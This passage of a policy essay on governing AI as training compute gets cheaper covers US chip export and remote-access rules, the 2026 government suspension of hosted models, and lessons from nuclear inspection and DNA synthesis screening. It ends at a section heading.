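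Even the large fleet gets cheaper to run. If better algorithms cut running costs threefold a year, as in the estimate from open-weight models, the same million agents would need fewer than 2,000 H100s after three years, though a fleet of the newest models would still be expensive.

Moonshot has had trouble serving even ordinary customers. In July 2026 it suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked compute, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). In October it cut the price of a million output tokens from 100 yuan to 68 with a new model, K3.1 Pro, but subscribers complained that they quickly hit their limits. One developer's test suggested that the old subscription had bought nearly twice as much use. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) attributes the problem to agents, which can consume millions of tokens on one complex task. China's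 daily token use reached about 500 trillion in June, almost four times the level of the previous December, and the country ran short of chips to produce tokens even as they got cheaper.

### The US rule on remote access

American willingness to withhold chips changed during 2026. From January 15, the Commerce Department reviewed some applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. By May 31, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was stressing a stricter rule, telling exporters that they needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips went elsewhere (BIS 2026).

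Chinese developers could still rent chips in other countries' data centers. A rule that took effect on November 19, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), was meant to prevent this. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes.

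An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40 percent of top speed, they would perform just under 10²⁵ operations, which happens to be close to the EU's threshold for a training run. The rule also adds together chips in "linked data centers", facilities networked to work as one. That makes it harder to evade the limit by linking smaller systems, as buyers did in the 1990s.

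Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, with an exception for companies based in the United States. While tightening these hardware controls, it formally removes a 2025 export classification for model weights, which was part of a wider rule that the government had already said it would not enforce.

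The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. This forecast comes from anonymous sources and concerns a rule one week old, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect. The effect Moonshot expects is also a delay. If algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, six months of progress cuts the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of about 2.4. A developer that lost a little more than half its chips could then train the same model six months later, provided it could still use other people's discoveries.

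Rival Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, in November. One of the sources blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation at American companies, and expected the chip rule to push the release into 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and, according to the company, matches models three or four times as large. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That gap would be substantially larger than recent estimates and would give defenders more time, but it would not keep any particular ability out of reach for long.

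### Withdrawing a model from use

The government acted much faster in June, when its target was a model on a company's servers. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary framework for access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

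Ten days later, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off every foreign national, including those on its own staff, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (notice quoted in Willison, 2026).

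Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without it. If that is right, the withdrawal kept very little from attackers. The directive gave no details of the government's evidence, so Anthropic's account is hard to judge.

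At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners. It reportedly got approval for a wider launch on July 8. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the June directive served as a threat to any company that might refuse to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June.

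"Licensing" seems a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, because a company asked for permission, waited and got it. But a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. Heath (2026) objects in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the security tests classified but publishing a compute or capability threshold, so that developers at least know whether the government will review their models.

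The episode is encouraging for an agency in one respect, because it shows that a government can stop public use of a hosted model worldwide within hours, and can reverse the decision if it was a mistake. It could not do the same to an open model such as GLM-5.3. The power also belonged to one government, which used it on customers in every other country without asking them. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An international agency that wanted to test American models would need to know this.

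### When a lead protects other people

If these controls keep the most capable models with a few supervised companies, everyone else benefits only if those models can be used to defend against weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues think this is often possible in cybersecurity. A company with a better model can look for flaws in widely used software and report them before weaker models are able to exploit them.

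A large developer's advantage from having a better model shrinks as a task approaches its performance ceiling. If last year's model already finds every serious flaw in a program, this year's cannot find more. Pilz and colleagues point out that the developer may still have an advantage in quantity, because it can run more copies of a model or run them faster. It could check ten thousand programs while an attacker checks ten. This is a good argument for using some of the large developers' inference compute for defense, although an attacker could still succeed by finding a flaw in a single program that nobody has checked.

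Some fields may favor attack even when the defender has a much better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A treatment has to work safely in the body, and then has to be manufactured and delivered to patients. Pilz and colleagues consider biotechnology a field where the spread of some models might pose an unacceptable risk even without a performance ceiling. If so, a lead is useful mainly as a warning. The leading developer learns that the ability exists before others reproduce it, and governments can use that time to restrict access to materials or stockpile treatments.

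### Other ways to get compute

Controls on American chips also give China a reason to make its own, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reports. According to Huxiu, DeepSeek plans to deploy at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. Huawei states that the chip is about half as fast as an H100, so these would equal about 80,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five or six weeks. The cluster would be large, but it would have less than 2 percent of the computing power Google had at the end of 2025. Huxiu reports that manufacturing, memory and packaging still limit Chinese supply. Lithography is also a limit. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but had not yet made working chips with it.

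Chinese chips are a bigger problem for American export controls than for an international agency. Once there is a second large supplier, the United States can no longer withhold chips on its own. An agency that both countries joined could count Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's, because both kinds take a large factory to make and a lot of electricity to run.

Smuggling would be a problem for both. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Leakage on that scale is tolerable if the aim is to keep a rival's total compute well below one's own, but not if the aim is to keep everyone below 1,000 chips.

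A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because chips share their updates after every batch of data. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets sites communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the combined version. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on three continents. The run used a trillion tokens of training data and took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

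Google had by then trained its much larger Gemini models across several data centers, but it owned the sites and the fast links between them. It is uncertain how well a covert group could do the same over ordinary connections. Splitting the run would not reduce the number of chips needed, but it would remove the large building and conspicuous power supply, so inspectors would have to rely more on sales records and rental accounts. Under the November rule, a run spread over ten rented sites might well count as linked, but each landlord would see only its own share.

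### Frontier risks and fixed-level risks

How much this matters depends on whether a danger comes from having a better model than others or from having one that is good enough. Frontier risks require one of the most capable models available. A state might use such a model to gain a military advantage, or a company might use it to speed up AI research until nobody could supervise the results. Pilz and colleagues observe that in zero-sum contests, where one side's gain is the other's loss, even a small lead can bring a disproportionate reward. A year-old model is of limited use for these purposes if a rival has the latest one.

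Fixed-level risks require only a set level of ability, however good everyone else's models become. Examples might include helping a novice produce a known toxin or breaking into a hospital that still runs ten-year-old software. Better models elsewhere do not make the toxin less poisonous, and they protect the hospital only if someone uses them to repair its software. As the compute needed to reach that level falls, more people can cause the harm.

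Many dangers require scarce resources in some cases but not others. A hacker probably needs something close to a frontier model to attack a bank that checks its systems every week with the newest models, but could get into a hospital with an old open model. An attack can also come to require scarce resources as it grows. A few hundred agents running an open model may be able to rob a few companies, but attacking the whole financial system at once could take enough agents for a cloud company to notice.

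Controlling chips and large clusters is therefore much more promising for frontier risks than for risks that arise at a fixed level of capability. An agency could know which companies could carry out the next large training run, inspect them and perhaps delay a release. For fixed-level risks, the same controls mostly determine how long people have to prepare. That time helps a software company that can fix a flaw in a week much more than a health service that needs years to develop a vaccine.

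## How nuclear inspection coped with cheaper enrichment

Nuclear inspectors have already faced a steep fall in the cost of a dangerous activity, uranium enrichment. In 1946, when governments first discussed international control of the bomb, enrichment required one of the largest buildings in the world. Twenty years later, a few dozen people could do it in a space the size of a school cafeteria. The IAEA kept working, but its inspectors had to change what they looked for.

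### International ownership, 1946

In early 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a board of consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal chaired the board, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its technical ideas. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that inspection alone could not police nations as long as they competed at the same dangerous atomic work.

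The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) proposed to end competition between nations over atomic energy by having an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. In the letter introducing the report, Acheson's committee approved of the plan partly because the agency would hold only the activities that threatened international security. Governments and private researchers would keep as much freedom as possible in everything else.

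An inspector's job would have been much easier if only the Authority could enrich uranium, because any other enrichment plant would have been a violation, whatever its owner intended. When states may own such plants, an inspector who finds one has to work out whether it is meant to supply a power station or a bomb.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised plan to the United Nations that June. He added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and would not accept foreign ownership of its nuclear industry. By 1948 the talks had failed.

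The IAEA, founded in 1957, was a much weaker body. It grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology, and states kept their own plants. Under the NPT, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons had to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, but in practice inspectors mostly visited sites the states had declared. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, describe the aim as deterrence through timely detection. Inspectors can alert other governments in time for them to act, but they can't stop a state from building a bomb.

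### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons about 90 percent. Engineers use separative work units to measure the effort of raising this share, so they can compare enrichment methods.

| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuge |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per separative work unit | about 2,400 kWh | about 50 kWh |
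| Power per square meter of floor | 10,000 W | 160 W |
| Size | 44 acres under one roof at Oak Ridge | a school cafeteria, for one bomb a year |
| Staff | 12,000 at Oak Ridge's peak | a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |

The figures for size and staff come from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By 1945 the Oak Ridge plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. The small centrifuge plant could run off a single diesel generator and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

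Centrifuge plants use less electricity, so they need no dedicated power station and give off little waste heat. Wood and colleagues say a centrifuge hall has about the same power density as an average food service building, which is too low for infrared cameras to pick out. So little uranium gas escapes that instruments more than a few kilometers away cannot detect it. Wood and colleagues conclude that searching for a covert plant is impractical unless somebody already knows where it is.

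Centrifuges also shorten the warning time for plants that inspectors do know about. A country can switch a centrifuge plant from reactor fuel to weapons material in days, and a plant sized to fuel one commercial reactor could produce enough material for dozens of weapons a year. Even if inspectors noticed the switch immediately, other governments might not have time to respond.

Still, enrichment got cheaper more slowly than AI training has. The Oak Ridge diffusion plant cost $512 million in the 1940s, or nearly $7 billion in 2014 dollars. A drop from that to $20 million is more than 300-fold in about 70 years, an average of 8 percent a year. The comparison is rough, because Oak Ridge had far more capacity and much of the fall came in one step. But the same fall would take less than three years at the 8.5-fold yearly decline worked out earlier for AI training.

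Critics fear that laser enrichment plants would be even smaller than centrifuge plants and use even less power. Lasers can separate uranium by exciting one isotope and not the other, but progress has been slow. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American company gave up on the national laser program in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and four years later dropped Silex, a rival Australian process, because it cost too much. General Electric bought the rights to Silex in 2006. Global Laser Enrichment, which is now developing it, applied in 2025 for a license to build a plant in Kentucky. Each move to cheaper enrichment took decades of investment, which gave governments some warning.

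### Kemp's case against supply controls

The United States built its nonproliferation policy in the 1950s on the assumption that most countries could not make the necessary equipment and would have to import it. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that this had stopped being true. The basic centrifuge of the 1960s needed manufacturing tools that were advanced at the time but later became common in ordinary industry. Nearly any state could now build one without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold, and could do so in secret because centrifuge plants are so hard to find.

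He based this on the history of about twenty countries' centrifuge programs and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he added that his team had spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently, and many, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

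Kemp inferred that something other than technology was holding these countries back. Most would have put security and trade ties at risk by building a bomb, and many faced no serious threat that a bomb would have countered. He argued that governments should therefore weaken the motives for building one, by reducing threats and by making the pursuit of nuclear weapons shameful instead of prestigious. He thought this would be hardest with isolated states such as North Korea, and with states that believed their existence was at stake.

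There is a strong case against relying on imports as a chokepoint, but a weaker one for abandoning controls, which Kemp doesn't propose. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he would keep them because they still slow work on better centrifuges and on other routes to a bomb. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, likewise read him as calling for a new balance between restricting supply and influencing motives.

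### Did the controls buy time?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that even civilian nuclear power, which gives a country many of the necessary skills, seldom leads to a bomb. A civilian program brings foreign scrutiny that makes secret weapons work more likely to be noticed, and it gives the country more to lose from sanctions. This fits Kemp's view that much of the restraint is political, but it also suggests that inspectors contribute, because a violation has to be detected before it can be sanctioned.

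Building a bomb has also become slower, which is odd if the technology has become so easy. The political scientist Jacques Hymans counted seven national bomb projects that began before 1970, and all of them succeeded, in an average of seven years. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, in an average of 17 years (McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, review his book). If the start date made no difference, all seven early projects would be among the ten successes only about once in 160 tries, so the drop in the success rate is probably not just luck.

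Hymans attributes the change to management, because the later projects were mostly in countries whose leaders interfered with their scientists. He thinks the NPT and shortages of technology explain much less. Some of the reviewers collected by McAllister and colleagues reasonably wanted more attention to other explanations, since Israel bombed Syria's reactor, American pressure helped stop South Korea's project, and Iraq lost a war. Several of the ten projects also relied on plutonium, so they can't be used to test Kemp's claim about centrifuges.

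Kemp and Hymans do agree that a state still has to know how to run a research program. Kemp thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed at this, and that technical obstacles make such weaknesses worse. If so, export controls would delay badly run programs a good deal and well-run ones much less. The delay helps an agency if somebody uses the time to change the government's mind.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

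During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and accounted for all the material Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at the same site. Much of the program used electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as wasteful, so suppliers were not watching for it as closely as for centrifuges.

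Iraq also began a covert centrifuge program in 1987. It went badly until several disaffected German engineers helped. According to Wood and colleagues, Iraq then built a modified version of an old European design and tested it just before the Gulf War reached Iraq in January 1991.

After Iraq lost that war, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. That June, acting on American intelligence, they caught up with trucks carrying parts of the separation equipment away from a site near Falluja, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. No declared uranium was missing, so material accounting had not failed in the narrow sense, but nobody had asked the inspectors to look for undeclared uranium.

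### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company. He copied its centrifuge blueprints, returned to Pakistan and used his European contacts to build the plant that fueled his country's first bomb. He later sold old Pakistani parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya, and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology too. Iraq turned him down because it feared a sting.

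The network's middlemen bought parts in several countries, often from workshops outside the main supplier states, so each government saw only a fraction of the trade. In October 2003, American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its program two months later. It had bought thousands of parts without getting a working plant, which suggests that a complete set of drawings was not enough to build one.

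Who was responsible is still disputed. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear trade, argued in a talk summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) that senior Pakistani officials had apparently backed the transfers to North Korea, but not those to Libya or most of those to Iran. If he is right, export controls had to restrain both a government and a private business. In 2004 the Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls and make private proliferation a crime. Wood and colleagues think the resolution is important but hard for poor countries to carry out.

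### How the inspectors adapted

Exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and published common rules four years later. The group's early export lists covered equipment made especially for nuclear work. Iraq had bought many ordinary industrial goods instead, so in 1992 the group added dual-use items, such as machine tools and strong materials. A longer list makes buying harder, but it also restricts more innocent customers, much as a lower compute threshold does. Kemp's objection also remains, because a list can't restrict parts that a country can make for itself.

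The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement, in May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more than before, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can also visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often at 24 hours' notice. This addresses what went wrong in Iraq, since inspectors can investigate whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate.

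More than 140 states have the Additional Protocol in force, but it binds only states that agree to it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times during disputes with Western governments. The reform also took six years from the discoveries in Iraq to the model text. If the cost of training a given AI model fell 8.5-fold a year, it would be nearly 400,000 times lower after six years.

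Inspectors have routinely used environmental sampling since the mid-1990s. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify single particles of uranium. The particles show how highly the uranium was enriched, and they are very hard to clean away. In 2003, samples from Iran revealed highly enriched uranium that the country had not declared. Iran said the particles came from contaminated imported equipment, and investigators eventually traced the source to Khan's network. Sampling works very well once inspectors are inside a building, but they need other information to know which building to inspect.

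The IAEA often learns about undeclared nuclear sites from governments. In 1992, its samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The United States then showed the IAEA's board satellite pictures of a suspected waste site, and the agency demanded access. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. In Iran, however, an opposition group exposed the Natanz plant in August 2002, after the enrichment program had been secret for more than 15 years. In 2009, Western intelligence agencies exposed another Iranian plant, at Fordow, before it opened.

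Commercial satellites now let the IAEA study sites without asking a government for pictures. The images can reveal a tunnel or a new building, but they are a poor way to tell a centrifuge hall from a warehouse. Relying on intelligence from governments also creates a political problem, because the states with the best satellites choose what to share, and an inspected country may suspect that those states will learn what it tells inspectors.

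### Iran since June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the inspectors' access to the bombed sites.

Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each. This matches the estimate by Rafael Grossi, the agency's head. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month.

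Inspections partly recovered for some months at the facilities that the attacks had not touched, and by November 2025 the IAEA had inspected many of them (IAEA, 2025). But Iran gave the agency neither access to the bombed sites nor reports on the material there. Grossi told the board in March 2026 that the agency could therefore give no assurance that Iran had not diverted the material (IAEA, 2026).

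The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and all field inspections stopped. Inspectors returned around the start of June, but only to the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA (2026). Later that month, the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By mid-November, inspections had not resumed at the bombed sites. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential document reported in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

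Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. It also objected to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its program and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential, the Associated Press reports. On November 29, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections under threat while the agency refused to condemn the strikes (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling. They told the agency's board on November 19 that the agency had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

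The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it left the world knowing less about the uranium Iran already had. That is more dangerous now that centrifuge plants can be small. Most of the work of reaching weapons grade is already done at 60 percent, so a small plant could do the rest. Even with better instruments, inspectors need Iran's permission to check the uranium, and Iran sees little reason to give it.

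### What AI has and what it lacks

The IAEA's tools depended on different things, and cheaper enrichment did not weaken them equally.

| Tool | What it depends on | Effect of cheap centrifuges | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier lists | Scarce equipment | Much weaker against capable states | Controls on advanced chips |
| Material accounting | Uranium that inspectors can count | Still works at declared sites | Chip counts, but nothing for copied weights |
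| Environmental sampling | Physical traces | Still works if inspectors know where to look | Power use and heat at large data centers |
| Satellites and intelligence | Visible sites and informants | Satellites weaker, informants still useful | Much the same, for large projects |
| Trade, alliances and sanctions | Something the state could lose | Little changed | Much the same for states, weak against private groups |

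A supplier list would be more effective for AI today than the nuclear one, because advanced chips are harder to make than a basic centrifuge. Even if China narrows that advantage, a private group is very unlikely to build its own chip factory.

Nuclear and AI inspection differ much more in the material they can account for. A bomb's worth of uranium missing from the accounts is about as serious now as it was in 1975. But because training keeps getting cheaper, a discrepancy of 1,000 chips might be harmless one year and alarming three years later. The chips can also go back to ordinary work after a secret training run, while the model's weights remain.

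Training a model also leaves nothing like uranium dust. An inspector who enters a building a year after a secret training run may find servers that have since run many other jobs. The inspector could learn from logs what the servers had computed, but the owner can delete logs far more easily than remove uranium dust. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to catch large projects while they were running, or rely on people who had worked on them.

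Kemp's preferred remedy is to influence motives, and for governments this carries over to AI fairly well. A state that depends on imported chips and foreign customers has something to lose, as Italy and Sweden did. But his history covers only governments, so it is little help with private groups that have no alliance or trade agreement to protect.

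## How biotechnology oversight changed as DNA synthesis became cheap

Biology never had an equivalent of enriched uranium for inspectors to measure. Microbes multiply, so a laboratory can destroy its stock and regrow it later from a small sample, and vaccine makers and breweries use much of the same equipment as a weapons program. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without creating an agency to carry out inspections. As DNA became cheap to make, much of the practical control passed to the companies that sell it.

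### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, bars its nearly 190 member states from developing, producing, acquiring, transferring or stockpiling biological weapons. It covers any microbe or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no peaceful justification. Because the treaty doesn't rely on a list of forbidden microbes, it includes organisms that nobody could have made when it opened for signature in 1972. But an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory intended as well as what it possessed.

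A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's original sponsors, secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing. The program employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

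In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch cheaters and would expose companies' trade secrets and US biodefense work. The first objection is fairly strong for a small laboratory but weaker for a program like the Soviet Union's, which would have been harder to explain to visitors.

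The treaty's support unit began work with three staff, and the 2022 review conference agreed to add a fourth. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff. CBW Events (2026) reports that negotiators have since agreed to give the unit a larger role but left the number of new staff blank.

The 2022 conference also created a working group on strengthening the treaty, which decides by consensus. Its August 2026 session ended with 93.5 percent of the draft report agreed at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States raised questions about making any verification arrangements legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, over trade. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology,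 while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a Washington security group that also works on biology.)

The working group's last session opened in Geneva on December 7. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that António Guterres told delegates the Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance. If agreed in full, the draft would create a scientific advisory mechanism and a mechanism for international cooperation, but for verification it would only set up another working group to continue the discussion. The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the process could implode without an agreement.

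CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread over half a century. That may be right, but it is hard to prove, because many armies also found such weapons unreliable. Still, a state that wants one today has to hide the work and lie about it.

### Asilomar and the funders

Scientists and the agencies that funded them built a different kind of oversight, which needed no treaty. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments.

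The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines the next year. They call for a biosafety committee at each research institution to review such experiments (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). A university that ignored the guidelines could lose its grants. NIH could change them without a treaty conference, and it relaxed them within a few years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than people had feared.

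Oversight through funders worked because few laboratories could do the research and most of them depended on public money. Private companies followed the guidelines largely by choice. The Asilomar meeting dealt with accidents and set aside deliberate misuse. A biosafety committee is a sensible check on careless researchers, but someone planning an attack would not seek its approval.

The US government still uses this kind of leverage. In July 2026, it issued a new policy on high-risk life sciences research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the head of NIH said some research was too risky to pursue, and that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting the rest.

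### The price of reading and writing DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases or nucleotides, and their order is its sequence. Sequencing machines read that order from a sample, and synthesis builds a physical piece of DNA from a sequence on a computer. Both used to be expensive, but sequencing has become cheap much faster than synthesis. The human genome figures below come from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, and the gene figures are approximate list prices.

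| Year | Reading one human genome | Buying a gene of 1,000 bases |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $95 million | $10,000 |
| 2007 | $7 million | $1,000 |
| 2010 | $47,000 | $400 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | $90 |
| 2022 | $525 | $70 to $90 |

The cost of reading a genome fell about 180,000-fold in two decades, or 1.8-fold a year on average. Much of the drop came between late 2007 and early 2010, when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines and the cost fell 150-fold. That is about ninefold a year, close to the 8.5-fold annual fall calculated earlier for AI training. The price of a made-to-order gene fell only about 1.3-fold a year until 2017 and has changed little since.

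At that pace, a 100-fold fall takes about 17 years, compared with 2.2 years in the AI example, so biosecurity officials had far more time than an AI agency would. They were also fortunate that the price of reading DNA fell faster than the price of writing it. Reading DNA gives a laboratory information, but the dangerous step of turning a file into a physical organism still requires somebody to write the DNA.

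### How companies came to screen their customers

In 2002, scientists in New York State rebuilt infectious poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. According to Epstein and colleagues, the science was not very surprising, because others had done something similar with natural material twenty years earlier. But the experiment changed the policy debate, since locking up virus samples achieves less if people can make the virus without one.

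A few companies had already started checking orders. The usual procedure has two parts. In sequence screening, software compares each order with a database of genes from dangerous microbes and genes for toxins. A specialist may then review the matches, many of which are false alarms because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous ones. In customer screening, the company checks that the buyer and the buyer's institution are real and have a plausible reason to want the material.

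In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The embarrassment encouraged DNA synthesis companies to organize. German firms drew up a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches, but these checks were expensive, and falling DNA prices were leaving little money for them. If a check cost $50, it would have taken 5 percent of the revenue from a $1,000 gene in 2007 and more than half of the revenue from a $90 gene in 2017.

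In 2009, two of the largest DNA manufacturers proposed replacing human review of orders with an automatic comparison against a list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. That November, they and three other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members commit to a common protocol for screening sequences and customers.

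The IGSC has since grown well beyond its five founders. China has no national screening rules, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that large Chinese manufacturers such as BGI and Tsingke belong to the consortium and attest that they screen. Smaller providers in many countries still screen inconsistently. A common protocol makes it harder for buyers refused by one member to order from another, but it does not stop them from trying sellers outside the group.

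The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that grew out of NTI's work, opened in 2024. It tries to make screening cheaper by offering free software, and it helps develop standards. It resembles the part of an international AI agency that would write tests and share tools, but it has no authority to inspect a company or stop an order. Companies join the IGSC or use IBBIS's software voluntarily or because their customers or funders require it.

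### US rules from 2010 to 2027

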